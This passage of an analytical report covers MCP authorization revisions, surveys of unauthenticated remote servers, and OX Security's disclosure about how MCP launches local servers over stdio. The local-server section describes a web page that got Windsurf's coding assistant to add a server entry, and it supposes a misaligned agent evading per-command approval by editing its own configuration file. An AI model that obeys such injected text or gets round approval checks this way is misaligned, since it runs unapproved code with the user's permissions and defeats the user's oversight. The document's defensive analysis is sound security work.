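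CIMD, like DCR, does not stop a malicious program on a user's computer from impersonating a legitimate desktop client. The program can present the client's address and listen for the reply on the same local port. The user then sees the correct name on the consent page and approves. CIMD also adds a risk because the authorization server has to fetch an address that a stranger supplies, which could be a private administration page on the server's own network. Carleton and Parecki admitted that another option might make MCP's authorization even harder to implement correctly, and argued that the project should adopt CIMD only if it was clearly better for most developers.

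The maintainers accepted the proposal. The revision of 25 November 2025 recommended CIMD and kept DCR only as an option for backwards compatibility, almost eight months after DCR first appeared in the specification. The code editor Visual Studio Code had supported CIMD since before this revision.

### Checking who issued what

The July 2026 revision concerned clients that use many authorization servers at once. An attacker who runs one of these servers can attempt a "mix-up" attack. When the client begins a login at the attacker's server, that server redirects the user's browser to a legitimate one. The user logs in there, and the legitimate server returns a code that the client can exchange for a token. The client still treats the login as belonging to the attacker's server, so it sends the code to the attacker.

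Under the new rules, a client must record the name of its chosen authorization server (the issuer) before opening the browser. If the response names an issuer, the client must compare the two names and stop if they differ. The Model Context Protocol maintainers described this as a low-effort defence against an attack that is more common where one client uses many servers.

The defence works only if the honest server names itself as the issuer in its response, because the client can't otherwise detect the mix-up. The revision recommends but does not require that authorization servers include the name, and a client may accept a response without it unless the server has advertised that it always sends it. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later revision. Until then, older authorization servers continue to work, but their users don't get the protection.

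The revision also ties a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them. If an MCP server switches to a different authorization server, the client has to register again instead of reusing its old ID and secret. Clients that use CIMD avoid this step because their web address is valid with any authorization server.

When an agent needs a new permission partway through a task, the client should now request it together with the permissions it requested before, because the new token might otherwise lack one that the agent still needs. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, presents this change as useful for long tasks that cross several systems. The change also means that an agent's token tends to gain permissions as a task goes on.

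Little in these revisions was new to OAuth specialists. Tabata points out that OAuth systems had for many years dealt with the concerns behind the July changes. Parecki cited existing security advice when he argued for restricting tokens to one server, and Mastodon had already documented the problems with DCR. This weakens the argument that early release was needed to reveal MCP's flaws. Early use may still have helped by bringing specialists into the project and making the repairs urgent.

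### A login under the current rules

Suppose a user wants a desktop assistant to read files from a server at `https://mcp.example.com`. The server refuses the first request because it has no token, and its response specifies the permission needed, `files:read`. The assistant uses the server's metadata file to find the authorization server and records its issuer.

The assistant then needs an ID. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets the order of preference. If the developer has already registered the assistant with this authorization server, the assistant uses the ID from that registration. If not, and the server supports CIMD, the assistant gives the address of its own metadata file as its ID, such as `https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json`. DCR comes third, and asking the user to type in an ID comes last.

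The assistant generates a random secret and opens the login page in a browser. The link to that page contains the assistant's ID, the address of the MCP server, the permission the assistant wants, a return address and a scrambled version of the secret. After the user logs in, the authorization server fetches the CIMD file. It checks that the address given in the file matches the assistant's ID and that the file lists the return address from the link. It then shows the user the assistant's name and asks for approval.

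If the user agrees, the browser returns a code to the assistant, along with the issuer's name. If this name matches the one it recorded, the assistant sends the code to the authorization server with the original secret and, again, the address of the MCP server. The secret shows that the program redeeming the code is the one that started the login, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.

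The assistant then repeats its first request with the token it gets back. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, was meant for this server and covers `files:read` before it sends any files.

### Whether authorization is mandatory

All this applies only if authorization is turned on. Developers' guides disagree about whether it is required. Tiwari (2026), for example, writes in *How to Add Authentication to Your MCP Server* that the November 2025 specification "mandates OAuth 2.1 + PKCE for public remote servers" (PKCE is the step with the random secret).

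In specifications like the Model Context Protocol's, MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a strong recommendation that developers may depart from for a good reason, and MAY marks a free choice.

| Revision | Authorization as a whole | DCR | CIMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| March 2025 | OPTIONAL | SHOULD | Not covered |
| June 2025 | OPTIONAL | SHOULD | Not covered |
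| November 2025 | OPTIONAL | MAY | SHOULD |
| July 2026 | OPTIONAL | MAY, deprecated | SHOULD |

Every revision of the MCP specification since March 2025 contains the sentence "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations." Implementations that support authorization SHOULD follow the OAuth framework if they use HTTP, but local servers that use stdio SHOULD NOT.

A remote server that lets everyone in complies with the specification, while one that asks for a fixed key departs from a recommendation. Strict requirements, such as checking whom a token was meant for, apply to those who adopt the framework. The specification does not quite require servers that use authorization to follow OAuth. The March 2025 text comes closest, because it requires "MCP auth implementations" to use OAuth 2.1. Later revisions place that duty on authorization servers.

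The misunderstanding is understandable, since dozens of MUSTs follow the one sentence that makes them conditional. Varda likewise wrote that MCP "requires" DCR, which was only ever a recommendation. The difference was small in practice at the time, because without DCR a client's developer had to build in an ID for each authorization server, or the user had to supply one.

Anthropic's products treat authorization as optional. Claude connects to remote servers that use OAuth and to those with no authentication, and Anthropic is testing support for fixed keys. A server found open to the public in a survey therefore poses a risk but does not necessarily violate the protocol.

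### How far MCP had spread before each rule

OpenAI announced support for MCP on 26 March 2025, the same day the first OAuth framework came out. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) reported that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents would support MCP first, followed by ChatGPT's desktop app and the company's main developer interface. Anthropic's largest rival therefore committed to MCP twelve weeks before the specification tied each token to a single server.

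| Date | New rule | Adoption at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None | Launch, with mostly local servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth framework | OpenAI announces support |
| June 2025 | Tokens tied to one server | PayPal already has a remote server |
| November 2025 | CIMD preferred to DCR | About 2,000 servers in the MCP registry |
| July 2026 | Issuer checks | More than 400 million SDK downloads a month |

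The adoption figures measure different things. The registry lists only servers that developers have submitted, so its 2,000 entries are compatible with the count of more than 70,000 potential servers three months later. The growth in SDK downloads during 2026 implies a rate of about 100 million a month shortly after the maintainers made CIMD the preferred method.

Before MCP had authorization rules, most of its servers were local, and the later OAuth rules don't apply to local servers, so developers probably had few remote servers to convert in March 2025. By the time the issuer checks arrived, the installed base was far larger, and the maintainers wrote the new rule so that old authorization servers would keep working.

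Deployed software also lagged behind the specification. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (January 2026) described the June 2025 revision as more widely implemented than the November one.

### Whether DCR is locked in

A year after CIMD became the preferred method, DCR is still in use. Claude, for example, normally uses CIMD only if the authorization server advertises support for both CIMD and clients without a secret. Otherwise it falls back on DCR and registers a new client on every fresh connection. Anthropic warns that this can leave a busy authorization server with a very large number of registrations, and advises operators of such servers to use CIMD or a client ID that Anthropic holds.

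The fallback exists because clients and authorization servers depend on each other. A client without DCR can't register itself with authorization servers that lack CIMD, and an authorization server that closes its registration endpoint shuts out clients that have no published file. Supporting both methods avoids these problems, which is why Carleton and Parecki could describe their proposal as "fully backward compatible". But an operator who supports both gets only part of CIMD's benefit, because strangers can still write to the database while the registration endpoint is open.

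As in the adoption example, a compatibility mode makes the change easy to begin but hard to finish. So far, however, this looks more like an ordinary transition than lock-in. The maintainers formally deprecated DCR only in July 2026, and the specification still allows it, so they planned for it to still be in use in December 2026.

The incentives are also better than they were for DNSSEC or early HTTPS. Operators of authorization servers bear much of the burden of DCR, because they have to maintain a growing database and an exposed endpoint. They can start to reduce that burden by adding CIMD, without waiting for anyone else. Many operators also buy their authorization server from a supplier or use an open-source one, so a few suppliers could move many deployments to CIMD at once, much as Let's Encrypt and the publishing platforms did for HTTPS.

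The early choice of DCR left MCP with an old method to retire. If Varda is right that hardly anyone used DCR before MCP, then MCP created most of DCR's installed base in the eight months before its maintainers recommended something else. They could have avoided this by waiting for CIMD, but remote servers would then have spent most of 2025 without a common way to identify unknown clients, and developers would probably have invented several.

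Removing DCR from the specification would be fairly simple. *Deprecated Features* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists the earliest removal as the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. Under the *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026), the project's core maintainers would decide while preparing that revision, after confirming that CIMD is still an active feature. They could shorten the wait to as little as ninety days if DCR turned out to have a serious vulnerability with no other remedy. They could also leave it deprecated for years, and they have not yet removed any feature under this policy.

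Removing DCR from running systems would take much more work. Authorization servers would need to support CIMD, including safeguards for fetching files from unknown sources, and advertise that support. Developers of desktop programs would have to publish a file on the web and keep it there. SDKs could keep supporting DCR for older revisions, since the policy doesn't require them to drop it. Some MCP products run a separate authorization server for each customer, and Claude will keep falling back on DCR for every customer whose server hasn't been updated. It would be lock-in if many of these servers still depended on DCR well after July 2027 and clients kept the fallback for them.

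## Whether deployed MCP servers followed the new rules

More than a year after the MCP specification gained its first OAuth framework, many remote servers still let anyone connect. Authorization is optional, so counts of open servers measure how widely operators have adopted protection, not how often they violate the specification. Published figures for the share of servers that are open range from under 10% to 100%, largely because researchers studied different servers and measured different things.

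### The largest count of live servers

For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues searched for typical traces of MCP on FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. They checked 100 of these by hand, and all but one were MCP servers.

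Of the 7,973 live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 (29.00%) used a fixed token or key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, the method the specification recommends.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, gave access to more than 5,000 of its customer records, including phone numbers and home or office addresses. The 40.55% figure therefore overstates how often missing authentication does harm, but the researchers don't report how many open servers they examined, so it's impossible to say by how much.

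Their method also misses servers behind firewalls and content delivery networks, which relay traffic for many websites. Operators who use these services may be more careful about security, so the true share of open servers could be lower.

### How 2,428 OAuth servers became 119

A server can use OAuth but implement it incorrectly. To measure how often this happens, Zhou and colleagues had to complete real logins. Registering a client by hand with every server would have taken too long, so they kept only servers that advertised Dynamic Client Registration (DCR), then removed those they couldn't test.

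| Reason for removal | Servers removed | Servers left |
|---|---|---|
| (All servers with OAuth) | – | 2,428 |
| Did not advertise DCR | 1,310 | 1,118 |
| Duplicated another server | 387 | 731 |
| Needed no authentication after all | 32 | 699 |
| Could not be tested | 573 | 126 |
| Finished the login without any action by the user | 7 | 119 |

Of the 573 untestable servers, 316 had strict company access controls, 207 failed to connect or run properly, and 50 had no working registration endpoint. The 316 were probably among the better protected, so excluding them makes the remaining sample look worse than OAuth servers in general.

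All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and together they had 325. DCR flaws affected 115 servers (96.6%), mostly because the servers did too little to check who was registering and where login results should go. A second group of flaws, found in 102 servers (85.7%), matters because MCP clients often run on users' own machines and can't reliably keep a long-term secret. Ordinary OAuth mistakes affected 34 servers. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over an account, though the researchers did not take over real users' accounts. Nine of the flaws are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

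The researchers sampled only servers that offer DCR, so the 96.6% figure applies only to those servers. Similar problems also occur outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

Some of these flaws look like neglect. For example, 81 of the servers didn't properly enforce PKCE, the random-secret step of the login. The MCP specification has required clients to use PKCE since March 2025, so a server could insist on it without shutting out any compliant client. On 72 servers, the consent page didn't show the user where the result of the login would be sent, which an operator can fix without anyone else's cooperation.

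The most common flaw, found at 114 servers, let a stranger register a client with any return address. Zhou and colleagues recommend accepting only approved address patterns, but this could shut out the unfamiliar clients that DCR exists to let in. They also recommend moving to Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD), but not every client has published the necessary file. The operator depends on other people's software to fix this flaw, so lock-in is a plausible part of the explanation.

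### Why Padilla's figure is so much higher

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 380 of 414 tested MCP servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Padilla, an independent security researcher, collected addresses in July 2026 from eleven sources, including software package registries, MCP directories and public logs of website certificates. Four rounds of scanning confirmed 640 servers, and Padilla tested 414 of them.

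It would be easy to set this beside the 40.55% from May and conclude that security had collapsed over the summer. But a server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or key. Padilla blurs this distinction by later calling the 91.8% a "rate of unauthenticated servers". The matching figure from Zhou and colleagues includes the servers with fixed tokens or keys:

(3,233 + 2,312) / 7,973 = 69.5%.

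The samples also differ. Padilla included only servers that completed the opening exchange with an anonymous caller. This excluded servers that required a login at that point, including many that use OAuth as the specification describes. Servers in the sample could still require credentials later, when a caller tried to use a tool.

Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed in the third round, 106 (22.8%) had tools that anyone could use without credentials. This is well below the May study's 40.55%, even though Padilla's sample leans towards open servers. Padilla's servers therefore look worse than the May study's by one measure and better by the other, and the two studies together can't show a trend.

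Padilla blames defaults more than careless developers, because the easiest way to set up a networked server still produces one without authentication. Padilla wants SDKs to turn on OAuth by default for HTTP servers. If Padilla is right, much of the problem could shrink as people launch new servers, without anyone having to cut off existing clients.

### Other counts of open servers

In July 2025, Goldberg reported in *Exposing the Unseen* that the security company Knostic had found 1,862 MCP servers exposed on the internet. Its researchers checked 119 by hand, and all 119 listed their tools to anonymous callers. (The other sample of 119 is the same size by coincidence.)

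*The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, by the cloud security vendor Wiz, reports that about 70% of the exposed servers Wiz found in cloud systems gave anonymous callers a full list of tools. Only about 42% returned real data when Wiz's researchers called a tool, which is a more serious exposure. About 10% exposed a sensitive system behind the server. Wiz also notes that many servers allow anonymous access by design. For instance, a server that answers questions about public documentation may have nothing to protect.

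*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) reports the lowest figure for open servers. Sohail tried 179 servers from two directories and reached 76, of which 63 required authentication and 7 were open. The other 6 connections failed. Of the 76, 56 came from Smithery, a commercial platform that hosts MCP servers behind a shared login system. 53 of those required authentication and none was open. Of the 20 from the official MCP registry, 10 required authentication and 7 were open.

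| Source | Servers examined | What was open | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 119 exposed servers | List of tools | 100% |
| Wiz | Exposed servers in cloud systems | List of tools | About 70% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | Tools, without any authentication | 40.55% |
| Padilla | 464 servers that answered anonymous callers | Use of tools | 22.8% |
| Sohail | 76 reachable servers from two directories | List of tools | 9% |

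Sohail cautions that people who choose Smithery may be more careful. But Smithery's shared system handles logins for every server it hosts, so the platform's design is probably the main cause. If so, one company can secure many servers at once. The sample is small, however, and 65 of the 76 servers used Cloudflare, a large content delivery network. Searches like the ones Zhou and colleagues ran may miss such servers, which could explain part of the gap between the two studies.

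Studies of source code can't show whether deployed servers followed the new rules. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers in the official registry and flagged 9.57% for accepting network connections without authentication. About 71% of the flags checked by hand were correct, which lowers the figure to roughly 6.8%. But the registry also lists local servers, which don't need a network login, and published code doesn't show how an operator has configured a running server. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the code of 10,121 servers for dangerous combinations of tools but contacted no live servers.

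### Which versions servers support

Reports of the protocol versions in use disagree even more sharply. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 MCP services on 28 April 2026, four days after the company began looking for them, and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Much of this increase probably came from the scanner finding existing servers. In the April data, 89.4% of services reported the March 2025 version, 8.3% the original from November 2024, and under 2% anything newer. Wiz, by contrast, found that nearly all the exposed servers in its data used the original version.

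The way MCP programs agree on a version probably explains much of this disagreement. In the protocol versions counted here, a client opens a connection by proposing a version, and a server that supports it normally accepts. A scanner that proposes an old version will therefore receive that version in reply, even from a server that also supports newer ones.

In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proposed the November 2025 version to servers from the official registry. Of the 523 servers that completed this exchange in November 2026, 338 (65%) agreed to that version, 65 answered with June 2025, 103 with March 2025 and 17 with the original. Roughly a third therefore seem not to support a version that was already a year old. Version support is also weak evidence about authorization, because a server can support the latest version without requiring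 a login.

Support for the July 2026 revision, which dropped the old opening exchange, was less common. Among servers whose behaviour Wang and colleagues could observe without logging in, 79.7% supported only the old connection method in October and 72.9% in November. Part of this fall occurred because one host went offline with 46 older servers. Of the 422 old-style servers they could observe in both months, 27 began to show support for the new method, including 16 on one web domain. Most of the 27, including those 16, had required a login for the new method in October, so they may have supported it already.

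None of the 98 servers that supported both methods in October had dropped the old one by November. This matches the prediction from the adoption example, though the revision was less than four months old.

### How quickly servers come and go

Of the 464 servers that responded in Padilla's third round of scanning, on 21 July 2026, 193 (41.6%) no longer responded three days later. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as previews of unfinished software and servers on developers' laptops. The turnover suggests that many operators don't maintain a stable service, which is bad for security. It also weakens the case for lock-in, because servers that disappear within a week can't delay changes to the protocol for years.

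The 41.6% may overstate the turnover, because a server missing from one scan may reappear in a later one. The number of servers Padilla confirmed rose from 140 to 464 between the second and third rounds, then fell to 296, and swings this large suggest that the scanning was uneven. The servers Padilla rated critical also lasted longer, with only 9 of the 41 from the third round missing from the fourth.

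Turnover was slower in other measurements. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents cope with changing MCP servers, found that the share of remote servers that were working fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over twelve weeks. Of the 626 registry servers that Wang and colleagues could observe in October, 68 were unreachable a month later. Excluding the one host that went offline, the loss was 22 of 580, or 3.8%. Operators who list a server in the official registry probably intend to keep it running. If lock-in develops, it should appear among long-lived servers like these, because they have time to gain clients that depend on them.

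Many deployed servers are also new, because the number of servers has grown quickly. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports that the official registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers between 30 April and 28 July 2026. At least 81% of the July entries had therefore been listed for less than three months. Some of those servers may have been running before they were listed, but the pattern is similar on the code-sharing site GitHub. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) counted 33,319 MCP-related projects there, of which 49.5% belonged to a second wave of growth. The number of new projects peaked in March 2026.

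### What the counts say about lock-in

Lock-in is unlikely to explain most of the open servers, because many of them seem to have appeared after MCP introduced its authorization rules, an OAuth framework, in March 2025. Goldberg reported 1,862 exposed servers in July 2025, and Zhou and colleagues later found 3,233 open ones. Even if every server in the earlier count was open and survived, at least 1,371 of the later ones (42%) would have been new. This estimate is rough. The true share could be lower, because the second team searched more widely and may have found old servers that the first had missed, or much higher, because many of the 1,862 have probably closed.

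Unsafe defaults, neglect and deliberate public access explain new servers that don't follow the rules better than lock-in does, because new servers have no existing clients to lose. Lock-in could still matter for the minority of old servers that people rely on, but a single scan can't show what happens to those servers over time.

Two scans a year apart could each find that 40 out of 100 servers don't require authentication. They may be the same 40 servers, which would mean that old servers don't improve. Or the first 40 may all have been shut down while developers launched 40 new ones without authentication. Better defaults in SDKs would do far more good in the second case.

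### A scan that could tell the explanations apart

Researchers could separate these possibilities by following the same servers over time and adding a random sample of new ones at each scan. They would group servers by the specification version that was current when each one launched. For each server, they would record whether an anonymous caller can list or use its tools, what kind of authentication it has, and every protocol version it supports. They would also need to judge whether its operator means it to be public.

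| Pattern over several scans | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Old servers stay open while new ones require a login | Lock-in, or neglect of old servers |
| Old and new servers are open at similar rates | Unsafe defaults, continuing neglect or deliberate access |
| Old servers add logins | Operators are catching up |
| Open servers disappear and protected ones replace them | Turnover is doing the work of upgrades |

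Even if old servers lagged behind new ones, researchers would still have to ask the old servers' operators whether a change would break any clients.

Launch dates are hard to establish. Bharti warns that the registry's publication date changes whenever a developer releases a new version, so an old server that has just been updated looks new. Researchers would need the date of the first version instead. Names can also mislead. Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved to a different host but kept the same registry name.

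Wang and colleagues have come closest to such a study. They drew 1,000 remote servers at random from the official registry and tested the same addresses on 24 October and 24 November 2026. A login requirement blocked their test at 292 servers in October and 275 in November. Most of this fall came from servers that went offline or stopped giving a usable answer. Only 8 servers that had been open to the test began to require a login, and 6 stopped requiring one. Among servers that completed the older opening exchange in both months, 491 agreed to the same protocol version as before and 20 to a newer one.

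Existing servers therefore changed very little in a month, but this doesn't show why. Wang and colleagues didn't divide the results by age or type of authentication. Of the 991 servers whose history they could retrieve, 581 had first appeared in the registry after late August 2026, so much of the panel was too new to show whether old servers are locked in. The researchers plan another scan for around 24 December and have published their data, including these histories. Others could therefore divide the results by age, but 14 changes in login requirements are too few to compare older and newer servers. At the same rate, a panel of 10,000 servers would produce about 140 changes a month, which might be enough for a rough comparison.

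## Starting local MCP servers: a design kept after researchers asked for a change

The OAuth rules don't cover local servers, where the main risk comes from starting the program at all. In an April 2026 report, the security company OX Security called MCP's way of starting local servers a critical flaw. Anthropic had already declined to change it. MCP was in wide use by then and OX had proposed specific fixes, so the refusal is a useful test for lock-in.

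### How a host starts a local server

A host keeps a configuration file with an entry for each local server. The entry names a program and the arguments to pass to it, for example Python and `notes_server.py`. To connect, the host passes the entry to the client code in the SDK, which starts the program through the operating system. The program runs with the user's permissions, so it can generally read any file the user can. The client then sends it an opening message and waits for a valid reply.

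The SDK doesn't check what the program is before starting it. The security firm Cantina shows that the official Python and TypeScript SDKs both accept the program's name as free text. If the program isn't an MCP server, the client reports an error, but only after the program has run. This order is hard to avoid, because the SDK has to start a program to find out whether it is an MCP server. Checking beforehand would require a list of acceptable programs.

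The design suits a developer's laptop because the person who writes the entry owns the machine and could start the same program by typing its name. The server needs no login and no internet connection. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server*, for example, recommends running the company's server locally to limit its exposure to the public.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and that the stdio transport is not a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach). Anyone who wants a local server to have fewer rights than the user must arrange that separately.

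### When other people can influence the configuration

All this assumes that whoever controls the configuration is entitled to run programs on the machine. Archestra's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* says stdio "assumes one trusted caller". Some later products broke that assumption, since a shared web service has many callers. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, lets people add MCP servers through a web page. Its developers meant it to run locally, but OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports more than 915 copies open to the internet, where a stranger could add a server without a password. The operator's machine would then run any program the stranger named.

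Letta, a hosted platform for building agents, offered only remote connections on its settings page, but its servers still accepted requests to start a local program. OX used this to run commands on Letta's servers. Letta has since fixed its hosted service.

AI coding assistants create a different problem because they can edit files, including the one that lists their own MCP servers. OX found that a malicious web page could make the assistant in Windsurf, a code editor, add an entry to this file. Windsurf then started the program named in the entry without asking the user. Other assistants, including Cursor and Claude Code, required at least one approval, though the user might not see what the change would do.

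The maintainers had already dealt with a related risk, links that install a local server in one click. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), a proposal that is now final, requires clients to get the user's explicit consent before running an installation command. According to Cantina, the client must show the exact command and identify it as potentially dangerous. This helps when a laptop's user is the one giving consent, but a consent box on LangFlow's web page would be shown to the same stranger who submitted the command.

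### OX Security's disclosure

OX started its research in November 2025. It first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users specify a local server. The team suspected a connector made by LangChain, a company whose software many agent developers use, and then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's SDK. They contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and published their findings on 15 April, after making more than 30 disclosures to affected projects.

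OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists ten products with CVE entries. LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT had released fixes, and Upsonic had added a warning. The other six, including Windsurf and GPT Researcher, had no confirmed fix. OX's team also ran commands on six live platforms and submitted a harmless test server to eleven MCP marketplaces. Nine published it without a security review, according to TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, while GitHub rejected it.

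Other researchers had found the same weakness before. The Hacker News (2026) lists five earlier CVE entries with the same underlying cause, including one in Cursor and one in MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers.

### What the exposure figures count

OX sells tools that detect this pattern, so it has a commercial interest in large numbers. Its headline figures also measure very different things.

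| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 150 million | Downloads of the SDK and of packages that depend on it |
| Up to 200,000 | Estimated vulnerable installations |
| 7,374 | Servers OX found on the public internet |
| 6 | Live platforms on which OX ran commands |

The first figure appears to be a sum of package downloads. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that supports OX's case, gives 73 million for Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, which add up to 152 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the SDK, so one installation may count twice. Download counts also don't show whether a stranger can change the configuration. On a laptop where only the owner can change it, the SDK is working as intended.

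The 7,374 servers come from a Shodan search. A local server that uses stdio doesn't listen on the network, so Shodan can't find it. OX presumably counted web applications, such as LangFlow, that can start local servers. Some of these would let any visitor start one, but others, such as LiteLLM, require a login.

VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* describes the 200,000 figure as an extrapolation from the public servers. The estimate depends heavily on the implied ratio of about 27 vulnerable installations for each one OX found (200,000 / 7,374). The flaws in the named products are well documented, but the total number of vulnerable installations is much less certain.

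### The case for a fix at the root

OX wanted Anthropic to change the SDKs so that they no longer run any command by default. It proposed several ways to do this:

- Manifest-only launch, in which a host starts only servers that someone has declared in advance.
- An allowlist, which would permit approved programs and block risky ones.
- A "dangerous mode" setting that developers would have to turn on before their product could run arbitrary commands.

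It also wanted marketplaces to require a signed security description for each server.

The argument for changing the SDKs is that one change would reach every product built on them. Otherwise, tens of thousands of developers, many without security training, must each discover and deal with the danger. The earlier CVE entries support this argument, since separate teams kept making the same mistake.

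Flowise, another tool for building AI workflows, is OX's best example. Its developers knew about the risk and allowed only certain programs, which is roughly what Anthropic expects of them. OX still got past the restriction, because some permitted programs can run other commands if given the right arguments. One of OX's own proposals, an allowlist of program names in the SDK, would have had the same weakness.

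### Anthropic's position

Anthropic called the behaviour expected and told OX that starting a program is an explicit part of how local servers work, and that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* quotes another reply, in which Anthropic said the report did not describe a valid vulnerability because an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". These statements reached the public through OX, and VentureBeat noted on 1 May that Anthropic had not issued a public statement itself.

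On this view, anyone who can edit the configuration already has authority to run programs on that machine, and the application has to keep everyone else out. Restricting the SDK might also achieve little, because an attacker who can choose which server to start can put the harmful code inside the server, where even a perfect check on the command would miss it. A developer of agent software made this point in the comments under Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

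Others agreed with Anthropic. LangChain said that application authors must check input from untrusted sources, and FastMCP's maintainers said the transport starts a program by design. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* also lists Amazon and NVIDIA projects among those that rejected its report.

Nine days after OX first contacted Anthropic, the company updated its security policy to say that developers should use stdio adapters with caution. OX's researchers said the update "didn't fix anything".

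The argument about user permission works reasonably well for Cursor, where the user has to approve the edit. It works poorly for Windsurf, where no approval took place, and not at all for LangFlow. The argument that applications must protect their configuration covers both Windsurf and LangFlow, and by that argument their developers are at fault.

### Whether the flaw is at the core of MCP

Some outside specialists accepted OX's findings but thought the headline was overstated. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, observed that the affected products were all programs that start MCP servers. A server that never starts another one, such as the one Smimite audited, doesn't have the flaw. Smimite therefore called OX's phrase about the core of MCP "a little generous" and described the problem as a common mistake in the software around MCP.

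Smimite also says Anthropic's official Python SDK is absent from the list of affected products. That's correct for the part used to build servers, but the code that starts them is in the client part, so OX is right that Anthropic wrote it. The code becomes dangerous when a product lets untrusted people or text determine what it runs.

In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, Hirschberg (2026) pointed out that many developer tools run commands from configuration files. Jupyter, which data scientists use to run code in notebooks, has started programs this way since about 2015. Hirschberg, whose company sells security software, rated MCP's usual safeguards medium, below those of one tool in the comparison but above those of several others.

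But Hirschberg also pointed out that these tools rely on a person to review the file before the program runs, and an agent can now write the file itself. This matters for stronger agents even without an outside attacker. Suppose a user requires approval for each command the agent runs but lets it edit files freely. If the host starts new servers without asking, a misaligned agent could get around the approval step by putting a command in the configuration file.

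### What manifest-only launch would have prevented

Under manifest-only launch, the host would have a fixed file that matches each server's name to an exact program and its arguments. If a request named the "notes" server, the host would look up what to run. The host would ignore any command in the request and refuse any name not in the file.

| Case | Would manifest-only launch have stopped it? |
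|---|---|
| A stranger adds a server through LangFlow's web page | Yes |
| Someone uses a permitted program's arguments to get past Flowise's restriction | Yes, if the manifest also fixes the arguments |
| A web page makes Windsurf's assistant add a server | Only if the assistant can't edit the manifest |
| A user installs a malicious server from a marketplace | No, because the user would declare it |

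Manifest-only launch would therefore have worked best for hosted products, where the operator can decide which servers to offer. For companies, Cantina recommends a very similar design in which users choose from a catalogue of approved servers and the platform works out the launch command.

On a laptop, the benefit depends on who may edit the manifest. If the user can add any server, the user's judgement is still the main safeguard, much as it is now. If only a central authority can add servers, someone who writes a small script for their own notes must get it approved before using it. A middle course is to let the user edit the manifest but prevent the agent from changing it. Hirschberg suggests borrowing a method from the tool direnv, which ties approval to a file's exact contents and requires new approval after any edit.

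Launching servers only from manifests would also have broken many existing setups. The servers could still have exchanged messages over stdio, but hosts would have refused to start them until someone declared each one. Many entries refer to a script in a particular folder on one person's machine, so no central list could have covered them. If a host had 10,000 users with five local servers each, someone would have had to declare or convert up to 50,000 entries.

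MCPProxy (2026) argued that Anthropic couldn't patch the behaviour without replacing the stdio transport, which would break hundreds of servers. That overstates the difficulty, because some of OX's proposals were much less drastic. The "dangerous mode" setting would have needed roughly one extra line in the code of each product that accepts arbitrary commands, and users could have kept their configuration files.

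But the setting would have protected less. A general-purpose host such as Claude Desktop has to start whatever server its user chooses, so its developers would have turned the setting on. It might have helped more with products like LangFlow, where it could have alerted developers to the danger and made risky code easy for auditors to find.

The small agent library llmist has tried a similar compromise. According to its *MCP Security* documentation, llmist allows a fixed set of programs by default and makes developers mark any other as trusted. The documentation warns that a permitted program can still download and run a malicious package.

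### What has changed since

Several products have fixed their own flaws, but the SDKs' basic behaviour remained the same for at least three months after the disclosure. In *The MCP stdio RCE Vulnerability*, dated 20 July 2026, Tiwari still described the transport as starting programs without validation or an allowlist, and told developers to defend themselves. Anthropic had given MCP to an industry foundation in December 2025, before OX contacted the company, but Tom's Hardware reported in April 2026 that Anthropic still maintained the SDKs.

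The project has also set up a Security Interest Group. According to Model Context Protocol, the group's responsibilities include setting rules for how clients verify a server's identity before using it. Such rules could help with malicious marketplace listings, but wouldn't by themselves stop a stranger from naming some other program in a web form.

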